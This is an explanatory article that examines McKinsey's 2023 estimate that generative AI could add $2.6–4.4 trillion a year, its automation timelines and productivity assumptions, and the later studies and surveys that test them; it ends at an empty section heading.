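# McKinsey's 2023 estimate that generative AI could add $2.6–4.4 trillion a year

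## What the report is and how its headline numbers fit together

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* is a report on how much the technology might be worth to companies and how it might change work. Partners at McKinsey & Company, a global management consulting firm, wrote it with the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the firm's economic research arm. It appeared on 14 June 2023, a little over six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

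Three of the report's estimates have been repeated for years in speeches and slide decks. McKinsey valued 63 business uses of generative AI at $2.6–4.4 trillion a year. It estimated that half of today's work activities could be automated at some point between 2030 and 2060. It also expected generative AI to add 0.1–0.6 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth through 2040. The dollar figure was repeated most, often without its lower end. *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy* (Gordon and Murray, 2023), published in Fortune the day the report came out, gave only the top of the range in its headline. The headline also credited three-quarters of the value to four "use cases", which in the report are whole business functions, such as software engineering, that each contain several uses.

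McKinsey's partners paid for the research, and no outside company or government commissioned it. But the firm sells advice on generative AI. Rodney Zemmel, head of McKinsey's digital business and a co-author of the report, said in an interview in Carrier Management (2024) that about 40 percent of the firm's client projects involved AI, and that it had served close to 500 AI clients in the previous twelve months. In 2026 McKinsey launched a joint group with Google Cloud to help large companies rebuild their operations around AI. McKinsey used its own judgment to decide which uses to count and how much each could save. A firm that sells AI projects has some reason to prefer a large total, which doesn't make the estimate wrong but is a reason to check how it was calculated.

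### Terms

McKinsey uses "generative AI" to mean applications that typically run on foundation models, which are very large neural networks trained on huge, varied collections of data. A single foundation model can do many jobs, such as summarizing a document, answering a question, drafting an email or writing computer code. A *use case* is one application of generative AI to a business problem, with a result that a company can measure. McKinsey's example is software that writes personalized marketing emails. The company could measure how much less it spends on writing them, and perhaps how much more it sells.

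Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Labor productivity is GDP divided by the labor used to produce it. That labor is usually measured in hours, but McKinsey counts full-time workers instead.

McKinsey's estimates of added productivity growth are best read as percentage points, although the web version of the report mixes percentage points with percent. Its list of key insights gives 0.1 to 0.6 "percent" a year for generative AI and 0.5 to 3.4 "percentage points" for all automation together. Further down the page, the units are swapped. If productivity grows at 1 percent a year, a boost of 0.5 percentage points raises that rate to 1.5 percent, while a boost of 0.5 percent, read literally, raises it to 1.005 percent, a change too small to detect.

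### Two methods that overlap

McKinsey estimated the value of generative AI in two ways. The $2.6–4.4 trillion a year comes from the use-case method, in which McKinsey listed 63 ways companies could use the technology across 16 business functions and put a dollar value on each. "Value" here means, roughly, the spending companies could save while keeping their current revenue, if they adopted these uses across the whole economy.

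In the other method, McKinsey divides about 850 occupations into more than 2,100 "detailed work activities", such as "communicating with others about operational ...". It then models when technology could perform each one. The automation dates, the productivity range and a second, larger dollar figure all come from this method.

The two methods partly count the same thing. Suppose an insurer's chatbot answers questions that clerks used to answer. The use-case method counts the saving in customer service costs, while the work-activity method counts the hours that the clerks can now spend on other work. Adding the two would count the same gain twice. McKinsey assumes that the cost reductions in its use cases come from higher labor productivity, and it removes the overlap before combining the two estimates. The combined estimate is $6.1–7.9 trillion a year, which covers the 63 uses plus the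 smaller gains that McKinsey expects when people in other kinds of knowledge work start using the technology.

### The sums

McKinsey adds each of its two figures for generative AI to an older estimate, which values the potential of all other AI and data analytics, from sales forecasting to route planning, at $11.0–17.7 trillion a year. To get each total, it adds the low ends together and the high ends together.

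| Trillions of dollars a year | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Older AI and analytics | 11.0 | 17.7 |
| Older AI plus the 63 generative uses | 11.0 + 2.6 = 13.6 | 17.7 + 4.4 = 22.1 |
| Older AI plus all worker productivity from generative AI | 11.0 + 6.1 = 17.1 | 17.7 + 7.9 = 25.6 |

The last row replaces the one above it. A McKinsey slide with the same figures has $13.6–22.1 trillion and $6.1–7.9 trillion on one chart. A reader could mistakenly add $6.1 trillion to $13.6 trillion and get $19.7 trillion, which counts the 63 uses twice.

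Subtracting the value of the 63 uses from the larger estimate of $6.1–7.9 trillion leaves $3.5 trillion at both the low end (6.1 minus 2.6) and the high end (7.9 minus 4.4). The whole width of the larger estimate's range therefore comes from uncertainty about the 63 uses. The remainder, which is more than half of the total at the low end, has no range at all. McKinsey is unlikely to have known the value of countless unlisted productivity gains more precisely than the value of 63 uses it had studied one by one, so the larger estimate probably doesn't deserve more confidence just because its range looks narrower.

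McKinsey also states that generative AI would increase the impact of all AI "by 15 to 40 percent". The 15 is the lowest value for generative AI divided by the highest value for older AI (2.6 / 17.7 = 0.147), and the 40 is the highest value for generative AI divided by the lowest value for older AI (4.4 / 11.0 = 0.40). The slide's other percentage, an increase of roughly 35 to 70 percent from worker productivity, is calculated the same way (6.1 / 17.7 and 7.9 / 11.0).

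The range of 15 to 40 percent comes from pairing the low estimate for generative AI with the high estimate for older AI, and vice versa. Those are the correct outer limits if the two estimates are independent, so that generative AI might disappoint while older AI does very well. But many of the things that would hold back one technology, such as slow-moving companies or poor data, would hold back the other too. The increase is 24 percent if both land low ($2.6 trillion / $11.0 trillion) and 25 percent if both land high ($4.4 trillion / $17.7 trillion). So on McKinsey's own numbers, the 63 uses add about a quarter to the potential of AI when both estimates land at the same end, and most of the spread between 15 and 40 percent comes from pairing opposite ends.

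The 35-to-70 percent figure also compares totals that cover different things. McKinsey's total for generative AI includes both listed uses and general gains in worker productivity, while its $11.0–17.7 trillion for older AI includes only listed uses. A fair comparison would include the older techniques' unlisted gains, which would lower the percentage.

### The earlier MGI studies

Neither method was new in 2023. The work-activity method goes back to a 2017 MGI study of automation, which found that workers spent about half their time on activities that companies could automate by adapting existing technology. The 2023 report raised that share to 60–70 percent, mainly because generative AI handles ordinary language much better than earlier software did.

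The 2023 report's estimate for older AI, $11.0–17.7 trillion a year, updates a figure from a 2018 McKinsey Global Institute discussion paper. *Notes from the AI frontier* valued more than 400 use cases, from 19 industries and nine business functions, at $9.5–15.4 trillion a year. The updated range is about 15 percent higher at each end.

In 2023 McKinsey described the earlier range as what "AI" could deliver, which is looser than the wording of 2018. The discussion paper reserved the term AI for deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, and gave deep learning only $3.5–5.8 trillion of the total. The remainder belonged to more traditional analytics and machine learning. This matters for how big generative AI looks. Against the full 2018 range, $2.6–4.4 trillion is a modest addition. Against the 2018 figure for deep learning alone it is about three-quarters as large, whichever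 ends one compares. (MGI put deep learning at "about 40 percent" of the 2018 total, and it got there by dividing low by low and high by high. A part has to move with its whole, so there was no real choice in that case, but it does show how much tighter a ratio looks when the ends match.)

Adding the old range to the new one also assumes that the two don't overlap. McKinsey has a decent case for this, because the 2018 paper considered generative adversarial networks, an early technique for producing artificial text and images, but left them out of the valuation as too new. The 63 uses in the 2023 report also exclude most of the numerical and optimization work that drove the older estimate. Some overlap still seems likely in marketing and customer service, where the 2018 paper already counted personalized offers and smarter call handling.

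MGI wrote in 2018 that its figures "are not forecasts for a particular period". They indicate what AI could be worth if companies used it. In the same paper, MGI reported that only about 20 percent of the companies aware of AI were using it at scale or in a core part of their business. It also pointed out that a use that works may still not be worth buying. An airline could board passengers by facial recognition, for example, but the benefit might not justify the expense and the privacy problems.

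### How an earlier estimate of potential turned out

An estimate of potential value is hard to check without a date, but MGI has published at least one large estimate with dates and later revisited it. In 2015, MGI estimated that the Internet of Things could generate $3.9–11.1 trillion of economic value in 2025. The term refers to physical objects with sensors or motors that communicate with computers over a network, such as robot vacuum cleaners or factory machines that transmit data on their own wear. *The Internet of Things* (Chui, Collins and Patel, 2021) used the same method to assess progress. Michael Chui, an MGI partner, later co-wrote the generative AI report.

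The method relies on three quantities for each use of the technology. *Scale* is the size of what the technology could affect, such as global spending on machinery maintenance. *Impact* is how much the technology could improve it. *Adoption* is the fraction of potential users who have installed it beyond a trial. Experts in each field supplied the adoption and impact figures.

| Trillions of dollars a year | 2015 estimate | 2021 estimate |
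|---|---|---|
| Value in 2020 | 1.1–3.6 | 0.74–1.6 |
| Value in 2025 | 3.9–11.1 | 2.8–6.3 |

Chui and colleagues sum up the 2020 result as $1.6 trillion captured, which is "in the lower end of the range" from 2015 but at the top of their own revised range. The bottom of the revised range is about a third below the lowest value that MGI had expected, and another passage of the report gives $1.3 trillion. Someone who had planned around the middle of the 2015 range, about $2.35 trillion, would have been too high by almost half if the true value was $1.6 trillion, and by a factor of two if it was in the middle of the revised range. Even the "actual" value is a judgment by experts. The national accounts don't show what the Internet of Things earned, partly because the estimate includes benefits to consumers that GDP leaves out.

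Slower adoption accounted for 75 percent of the cut to the top estimate for 2025, and smaller benefits per use for the other 25 percent. Changes in scale, such as a weaker oil industry, hardly mattered. MGI found that technology was generally not the constraint and that customers saw real value in it. But companies got stuck at the trial stage, with 70 percent of manufacturers unable to expand beyond pilot projects. In factories, where MGI expected the most value, the estimate for 2020 fell from $350–1,075 billion to $140–360 billion. Homes were the only setting that beat expectations at both dates, helped by products such as robot vacuum cleaners, whose adoption in developed countries rose from 3 to 10 percent.

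MGI responded by projecting slower growth over a longer period. Its 2021 report estimated $5.5–12.6 trillion for 2030, with the top figure slightly above the old one for 2025. Axios' *Internet of Things projected to generate up to $12.6 trillion by 2030* (2021) cautioned that it was far from certain all of that value would materialize.

One case can't establish how much to discount McKinsey's other estimates, and generative AI, which often needs only a web browser, should be easier to install than sensors on a production line. The comparison is still a reason to read the 2023 figure carefully, because the Internet of Things estimate was constructed more cautiously. It already allowed for partial adoption, and its error was in adoption. The $2.6–4.4 trillion figure includes no such allowance and no date, so slow adoption can't refute it, and a company or finance ministry can't use it to predict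 how much of the money to expect by any particular year. McKinsey has since described a similar gap. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* covers a later study in which the firm finds that AI use and investment are growing while a "sustained impact on performance is elusive", and that most applications speed up existing work without changing how companies organize it.

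## The $2.6–4.4 trillion from 63 uses of generative AI

McKinsey's dollar figure is a long sum of small products. For each use, and each industry in which companies could adopt it, McKinsey multiplied four numbers:

*value = industry revenue × the function's share of revenue × the share of that cost the use affects × the percentage gain*

To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, suppose an industry earns $1 trillion a year and spends 3 percent of it, or $30 billion, on customer service. If a chatbot could affect half of that cost, $15 billion, and would make the affected work 20 percent cheaper, it would be worth $3 billion a year in that industry.

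An industry's revenue is easy to look up, but the other three numbers are much harder to check because McKinsey drew on its own database of AI uses and on interviews with more than 100 experts. Errors in these numbers also multiply. If each is 20 percent too high, the result is 73 percent too high (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). Random errors would partly cancel across the 63 uses, but general optimism about the technology would still make the total too high.

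Some uses are meant to raise sales, and McKinsey converted those gains into cost savings too. For example, if a company spends $100 million on marketing and generative AI lets each marketing dollar bring in 10 percent more sales, the company could get its present sales for about $91 million. McKinsey's method values that use at about $9 million, however large the extra sales would have been. This is sensible for an estimate of the whole economy, because much of what one company gains from better advertising comes from its competitors, and adding up every company's extra sales would count those transfers as new value.

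### Where the value is

McKinsey's 16 business functions fall into nine groups.

| Business function | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Marketing and sales | 760–1,200 |
| Software engineering | 580–1,200 |
| Customer operations | 340–470 |
| Supply chain and operations | 290–550 |
| Product research and development | 230–420 |
| Risk and legal | 180–260 |
| Strategy and finance | 120–260 |
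| Talent and organization | 60–90 |
| Corporate IT | 40–50 |
| Total | 2,600–4,400 |

(The high ends add up to $4,500 billion because of rounding.) McKinsey attributes about 75 percent of the value to four areas, which are marketing and sales, software engineering, customer operations, and research and development. Together they account for $1,910 billion of the $2,600 billion at the low end (73 percent) and $3,290 billion of the $4,400 billion at the high end (75 percent). Supply chain and operations is larger than research and development at both ends, but it combines several of McKinsey's 16 functions.

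McKinsey also gives the gain in each main function as a percentage of company spending on that function. The spending figures below are calculated from the gains and percentages, and McKinsey did not publish them.

In customer operations, the estimated gain is $340–470 billion, or 30–45 percent of the function's cost. This implies spending of $1.13 trillion using the low ends of both ranges (340 / 0.30), or $1.04 trillion using the high ends (470 / 0.45). In software engineering, the estimated gain is $580–1,200 billion, or 20–45 percent of cost, which implies spending of $2.9 trillion (580 / 0.20) or $2.7 trillion (1,200 / 0.45).

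In both functions, the implied spending is nearly the same at the low and high ends of the dollar range. So nearly all of the range comes from the assumed percentage gain, and McKinsey seems to have treated the spending itself as known. The $2.8 trillion implied for software looks high. It comes to nearly $100,000 for each of the about 28.7 million developers that Evans Data, a market research firm, projected worldwide by 2024, and salaries in India and Eastern Europe are far below that. The spending also covers managers, contractors and tools, which might explain the difference.

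### What "value" leaves out

The estimate assumes full adoption in an economy the size of 2022's. It is a gross figure that excludes what companies would have to pay to get the savings, such as software licenses and staff training. A system that saves a company $10 million a year and costs $8 million a year would count as $10 million, though the company is only $2 million better off.

McKinsey's estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out entirely new products and services, which could be worth more than all the savings. The Belfer Center (2026), a research center at Harvard, treats shifting work from people to AI as one of many ways companies can create value. In 2026 McKinsey itself wrote, in a summary of another of its articles, that AI's "largest gains rarely come from labor savings alone".

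People often mistake the $2.6–4.4 trillion for extra GDP. The World Economic Forum (2023) republished McKinsey's summary, which compares the figure with the size of the United Kingdom's economy. The comparison helps with scale but can encourage that mistake. When a company needs fewer hours for the same work, the saving raises GDP only if somebody uses the freed hours to produce something else.

McKinsey has also described the figure in two incompatible ways. The technical appendix defines it as savings at unchanged revenue. But Fast Company's *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year*, which MGI wrote and hosts on its website, describes the same range as "global corporate profits". It also forecasts $400–660 billion a year in operating profits for retailers and makers of consumer goods.

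Savings become profits only if prices stay where they are. If every insurer cuts its costs by $10 per policy, one of them can lower its price by $5, win customers from the others and still earn more on each policy than before. The others have to respond, and in a competitive market the price keeps falling until most of the $10 has gone to policyholders. An insurer keeps the saving longer if its rivals can't copy the system or if customers rarely switch. Anyone can buy generative AI, so copying should be easier than with most technologies. AI suppliers could also take a share through higher prices, and skilled workers through higher pay. Savings that go to customers, suppliers or workers are still real, but it is inaccurate to call them "corporate profits".

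McKinsey answers doubts about accuracy by calling its estimates "directional rather than precise". A company deciding whether to look at marketing before human resources needs only the order of the functions, but that order also depends on the assumed gains. If the gain in software engineering were 10 percent instead of 20–45 percent, software would be worth about $280 billion, which is below the low end of the range for supply chain and operations.

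### Testing the assumed gains

For customer operations, McKinsey cited *Generative AI at Work*, a 2023 working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company as it gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during customer chats. The gradual rollout let the economists compare agents who had the tool with agents who were still waiting for it. Agents with the tool resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. Novices and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced agents hardly improved.

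An agent who resolves 14 percent more issues per hour spends 12 percent less time on each one (1 / 1.14 = 0.88). Reducing $1.1 trillion of spending by that share would save roughly $135 billion, or 40 percent of McKinsey's low estimate. McKinsey expected most of the remaining savings to come from customers who would never reach a human agent. It estimated that generative AI could reduce the number of contacts that people handle by up to half, depending on how much a company had already automated.

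If agents with the tool work 14 percent faster, software would also have to handle about 20 percent of their contacts to cut costs by 30 percent, and about 37 percent to cut them by 45 percent. This assumes that all costs are proportional to agents' time and that the remaining contacts are no harder than average. Neither assumption is quite right. Chatbots, for example, take the easy questions first. Those shares seem plausible, but the study didn't test chatbots that replace agents, so it supports less than half of even the low estimate.

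The evidence on software has varied much more. McKinsey cited a 2023 experiment with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Sida Peng and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56 percent less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The experiment tested only one short task that involved no existing code, and the companies behind it sell the tool. McKinsey's range of 20–45 percent is well below 56 percent, which makes sense because software engineers do much more than write new code.

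METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

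That slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up experiment with newer tools. Developers who had returned from the original study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that a small slowdown was still possible. METR thought they probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some kept the tasks for which they most wanted it out of the experiment.

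A reader in 2026 could order these studies by how much the workers already knew. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on an online forum, does roughly this and concludes that the gain depends on "the distance between the worker and the model". METR's follow-up fits this idea and adds that the distance changes quickly as models improve. The idea also points to a weakness in McKinsey's formula, which applies a percentage gain to a share of the function's cost. Experienced people cost more per hour than novices, so if they gain less from the technology, the average gain per worker overstates the saving in dollars.

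Faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company, either. Neely (2026) reports in *The 25 percent problem (McKinsey)* that, according to a McKinsey session on technology trends, only about 25 percent of companies had significantly improved their pace or output with AI in software engineering. Neely, a consultant, suspects that code now reaches the same review and approval steps sooner and then waits there. He calls this a hypothesis, which a company could check by timing its projects from idea to release.

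### What companies reported in 2026

McKinsey surveys companies about AI every year. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 1,719 people at all levels of their organizations answered the survey between May 4 and June 8. Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function, and 44 percent said it was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38 percent a year earlier.

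Only 37 percent of respondents attributed any of their organization's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) to AI, about the same share as in 2025. McKinsey classed about 6 percent as high performers, meaning they credited AI with at least 5 percent of EBIT and described its effect as significant. But 80 percent said that AI had improved their own productivity. The developers METR studied are a reason not to rely on that figure, since they were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

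Earnings are an imperfect test of the 2023 estimate. If competition forces companies to pass savings on to customers, AI could create plenty of value while EBIT stays flat. Costs within each function are a better test, because savings should show up there whoever ends up with the money. Among respondents whose organizations used AI in service operations, 38 percent said it had lowered the function's costs over the past year, and 7 percent reported a fall of at least 20 percent. In software engineering, about a third reported lower costs, and about 5 percent reported a fall of at least 20 percent.

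McKinsey's 2023 assumptions were 30–45 percent in customer operations and 20–45 percent in software engineering. The survey covers a single year in companies mostly still expanding their use of AI, while the assumptions describe full adoption. A software team that gets faster may also build more instead of spending less. So the survey doesn't refute the estimate, but three years after McKinsey published it, very few companies were saving that much in one year.

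In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026, 14 percent reported that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that operating costs, including the fees companies pay AI suppliers for each piece of text a model processes or generates, had limited AI use at one in five organizations. Prices per unit had fallen, but companies were using so much more that their bills rose.

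### The AI value curve

These running costs are the main addition in McKinsey's estimate *The AI value curve*, published on October 14, 2026. Its central figure is $2.52 trillion a year worldwide. McKinsey presents the estimate as a way to find where companies can use AI most cost-effectively.

ZDNet Korea's *AI에 일 맡기면…CEO는 시간당 20달러 아끼고 웨이터는 손해* (2026) explains that McKinsey takes the cost of an hour of human work and subtracts the cost of having AI do the same work, including the time people spend reviewing and redoing the output. It multiplies the difference by the number of hours generative AI could take over, counting only the tasks for which AI is cheaper. The calculation covers 831 occupations, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026), and the cost of labor includes benefits and employers' overhead.

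McKinsey also calculated that if AI cost 30 percent more, the total would fall by $850 billion, or 34 percent, to $1.67 trillion. The United States' share would fall from $960 billion to $640 billion, according to IANS's *AI could create $2.5 trillion in annual value globally* (2026). McKinsey was testing the model's sensitivity, not forecasting prices, though ZDNet Korea adds that recent AI prices have moved by more than 30 percent.

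The subtracted costs can be estimated by another back-calculation, from the size of that drop. If companies kept using AI for exactly the same tasks, a 30 percent increase in these costs could remove $850 billion only if they started at $2.8 trillion (850 / 0.30). In practice, companies would reduce the loss by no longer using AI where it cost more than it saved, so the starting costs must be at least $2.8 trillion. The human labor that AI replaces in the model would then cost at least $5.3 trillion, and running and checking the AI would use up more than half of that. The 2023 estimate counted savings before subtracting costs of this kind.

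ZDNet Korea describes a rule that McKinsey borrowed from David Tepper, the chief executive of Ascerta. Using an AI agent is worthwhile if its chance of success is higher than the time needed to check its work divided by the time needed to do the work by hand. For a one-hour task that takes ten minutes to check, the agent has to succeed only about 17 percent of the time (10 / 60). The rule leaves out the agent's fees and assumes that the person checking catches every mistake, which is doubtful for subtle errors in a contract or a program.

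Subtracting costs changes which jobs look attractive. Averaged worldwide, the gain after costs is about $20 an hour for chief executives, about $6 for software developers and only about $1.50 for customer service agents, and it is negative for waiters. Wages explain much of this, because McKinsey assumes that AI models cost the same everywhere. In the United States, where developers earn far more than the world average, their gain is a little over $30 an hour. Customer service was one of the four leading areas in 2023, but with a gain of only $1.50 an hour, a modest increase in AI prices could wipe out the benefit in low-wage countries.

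McKinsey's 2023 and 2026 estimates measure different things. In 2023 it valued 63 selected uses as a share of what companies spend on each function, and included better returns on marketing. In 2026 it valued hours of existing work across hundreds of occupations, at current wages and AI prices. The 2026 total of $2.52 trillion is therefore not the 2023 estimate minus costs, although it is just below the old minimum of $2.6 trillion. If it were, the value in every industry should have fallen. But McKinsey now puts the value in finance and insurance at $530 billion. In 2023 it put banking at $200–340 billion, and insurance, which it counted separately, was too small to make up the difference.

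The new figure also leaves out some costs. EconoTimes lists infrastructure, platforms, training and organizational change among them, and McKinsey acknowledges that they would reduce companies' gains. McKinsey did not estimate how companies, workers and customers would divide the money.

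## The estimate that half of today's work could be automated between 2030 and 2060

McKinsey estimates that companies could have automated half of what people now do at work by some year between 2030 and 2060. It gives no date for the $2.6–4.4 trillion a year that generative AI could add.

McKinsey gets these dates by modeling about 2,100 work activities. For each activity, it estimates when machines could do it, how long developers would need to build a usable product, when that product would cost less than a worker, and how quickly employers would then adopt it. McKinsey runs the model with the fastest plausible value for every assumption to get the early scenario, and with the slowest to get the late one.

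### The four stages of the model

The model begins with technical feasibility. McKinsey divided human performance into 18 capabilities, such as understanding language, moving around and sensing emotions, and rated how much of each capability an activity requires. Covering 2,100 activities took nearly 38,000 ratings, so McKinsey matched keywords in the activities' descriptions to capabilities and added manual checks. It also surveyed experts on when machines would reach each level of each capability. An activity counts as automatable only when machines are good enough at everything it requires, so one missing capability can delay its automation for years.

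The next stage adds the time it takes to develop a solution. For example, once a language model can understand a complaint, developers still have to build a product that an insurer can connect to its customer records.

The next stage is economic feasibility, when a solution costs less than the worker and employers start adopting it. McKinsey assumes that software initially costs 0–20 percent of the highest hourly wage and hardware 20–70 percent. At 0 percent, cost never delays the adoption of software. That figure now looks clearly too low. In McKinsey's 2026 estimate of the AI value curve, running and checking AI cost more than half as much as the replaced labor would have, although the two percentages refer to different wages and aren't strictly comparable.

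The last stage is the spread of the technology among employers, for which McKinsey uses the Bass diffusion model, a standard formula from marketing research. It gives the share of eventual adopters who have adopted after *t* years:

*F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p + q)t))*

Here *p* measures how readily employers adopt on their own initiative, and *q* measures how strongly they imitate others. Employers who haven't yet adopted do so at a yearly rate of *p + qF*. If *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.7, the rate is 2 percent at the start and 37 percent once half have adopted (0.02 + 0.7 × 0.5). Adoption therefore follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off.

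McKinsey fitted the curve to 16 past technologies, which took 8 to 27 years to level off. Adoption reaches the halfway point after about 5 years in the early scenario and about 16 in the late one. The values above give 5 years, and a *p* of 0.005 with a *q* of 0.24 gives 16. (These values are illustrations chosen to match the halfway points, not McKinsey's own.)

Sorting customer complaints by department shows how the stages fit together. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the cost percentages and the halfway points. In the late scenario, machines read well enough in 2027 and developers need three years, so the product is ready in 2030. The highest wage for this work is $50 an hour, so the software starts at $10. In a country where clerks earn $25, companies adopt it as soon as it is ready. Where clerks earn $4, companies wait until about 2039, if the software's cost falls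 10 percent a year. Machines do half of this work by 2046 in the high-wage country and by 2055 in the low-wage country.

In the early scenario, machines read well enough in 2023, development takes one year and the software costs nothing. Machines then do half of the work by 2029 in both countries. For the high-wage country, the scenarios are 17 years apart. How fast employers adopt the software accounts for 11 of those years, so with these numbers the assumption about adoption matters more than the assumption about AI.

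### What changed in 2023

McKinsey moved its range for when half of all work could be automated from 2035–2070 to 2030–2060, and the midpoint from about 2053 to 2045. It did so because the share of working time that could technically be automated had risen from about 50 percent to 60–70 percent since MGI's 2017 study.

A chart in McKinsey's *Automatic for the people* shows that most of the change was in knowledge work. It gives the share of each type of activity that technology could automate, with and without generative AI.

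| Type of activity | Without generative AI (%) | With generative AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Applying expertise | 24.5 | 58.5 |
| Managing | 15.5 | 49.0 |
| Interfacing with stakeholders | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| Processing data | 73.0 | 90.5 |
| Collecting data | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Unpredictable physical work | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| Predictable physical work | 72.5 | 73.0 |

Many of these activities had been hard to automate because software lacked the necessary language skills. According to McKinsey, activities that take up 25 percent of all working time require an understanding of natural language. Lawyers' work was hard to automate mostly because software couldn't read and write well enough, and generative AI can. Better language skills don't help automate plumbing, which is difficult because pipes are in awkward places. Data processing also gained less, partly because older software could already do most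 of it.

The early date of 2030 is fairly easy to reproduce. If technology can already automate 70 percent of working time, employers have to adopt about 71 percent of that potential (50 / 70) to automate half of all work. The fast curve reaches that level in a little over six years, or about 2030 when counted from 2023. The early scenario therefore requires almost no further progress in AI, but it requires employers everywhere to start at once and adopt very quickly. On the slow curve, with a potential of 60 percent, the same calculation gives more than 20 years, or a date around 2045. The other 15 years before 2060 have to come from slower assumptions elsewhere in the model.

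The midpoint, 2045, is just the average of 2030 and 2060, though people sometimes read it as McKinsey's best guess. The earlier midpoint, 2053, was likewise the average of 2035 and 2070, rounded up. McKinsey didn't assign probabilities to the years in between, so nothing in the model makes 2045 more likely than 2038 or 2055. The ends of the range are also less likely than they may seem, because each requires every assumption to be wrong in the same direction.

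The experts' dates are another weak point. In the 2017 analysis, the earliest date for machines to match the median person at understanding natural language was 2027, which the 2023 analysis revised to 2023. The experts' estimate was at least four years too late for the capability that turned out to matter most, and the scenarios cover only the range of dates that experts consider plausible.

### The 2025 update for the United States

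Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) updated the US estimate of technical automation potential in the McKinsey Global Institute's November report, *Agents, robots, and us*. They estimated that existing technology, including some that has only worked in a lab, could automate 57 percent of US work hours, with "agents" accounting for 44 percentage points and "robots" for 13. They use "agents" for any technology that automates nonphysical work, though the word usually means AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

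The new US estimate of 57 percent is lower than the 60–70 percent of 2023, despite more than two years of rapid progress. The 2023 figure is global, while the new one covers only paid work in the United States, but the choice of scenario probably matters more. The European edition, also called *Agents, robots, and us* (Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2026), puts the share for ten European countries at 58 percent. According to a chart note in that edition, the European share comes from the late scenario of expert estimates, and the early scenario for the world is still 60–70 percent. The US split appears on the same chart, so the 57 percent is very likely a late-scenario figure too, which makes it closer to a cautious minimum than to a downgrade of the 2023 estimate.

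Robots look less capable in the 2025 study than they did in 2023. About 35 percent of US work hours require physical capabilities, and the 2025 study classifies 13 of those 35 percentage points as automatable, which is 37 percent of physical work. The 2023 chart had 46 percent even for unpredictable physical work. The two studies group activities differently and may use different scenarios, which could explain some of the drop.

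None of these shares is a forecast of job losses. If software takes over half of what two accountants do, their employer could dismiss one of them, or keep both and take on more clients. The McKinsey Global Institute gives the example of radiologists, whose numbers in the United States grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024 while AI got much better at reading scans. The model also counts only activities that exist today. If the accountants use the freed hours to check the software's work, the model counts the hours saved but not the new task.

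### The case that the dates are too late

The strongest recent challenge to McKinsey's dates comes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35–65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

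Their main evidence is that AI already appears to be speeding up AI development. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speedup by November 2026 was below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. If AI is already speeding up its own development this much, dates from a 2023 survey of experts are probably too late.

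The forecast depends heavily on one rough estimate for one company, and the forecasters warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors. Their dates also move a lot. Earlier in 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group has also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

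But suppose they are right, and AI can do all white-collar work at the start of 2028. About two-thirds of US work hours are nonphysical, so employers would have to automate three-quarters of those hours to reach half of all work. That would take six or seven years on the fast curve and about 20 on the slow one. Half of US work would then be automated between about 2034 and 2048, even if developing the products took no time and cost were no obstacle. Much better AI would therefore rule out the late end of McKinsey's range, but it wouldn't bring the early end forward, because the early scenario already assumes that adoption began around 2023.

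For half of today's work to be automated before 2030, AI would have to speed up its own adoption, which is plausible. Unlike the 16 older technologies, AI that can do any office job could help install itself by rewriting a company's old software and training its staff. New companies built around AI could also take customers from slower ones. But better AI doesn't automatically shorten a licensing procedure or settle who pays when the software makes a mistake. The McKinsey Global Institute points out that electricity took more than 30 years to spread. Cloud computing had been generally available since the mid-2000s, but by 2023 only about a fifth of companies used it for most of their software.

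### How quickly businesses are adopting AI

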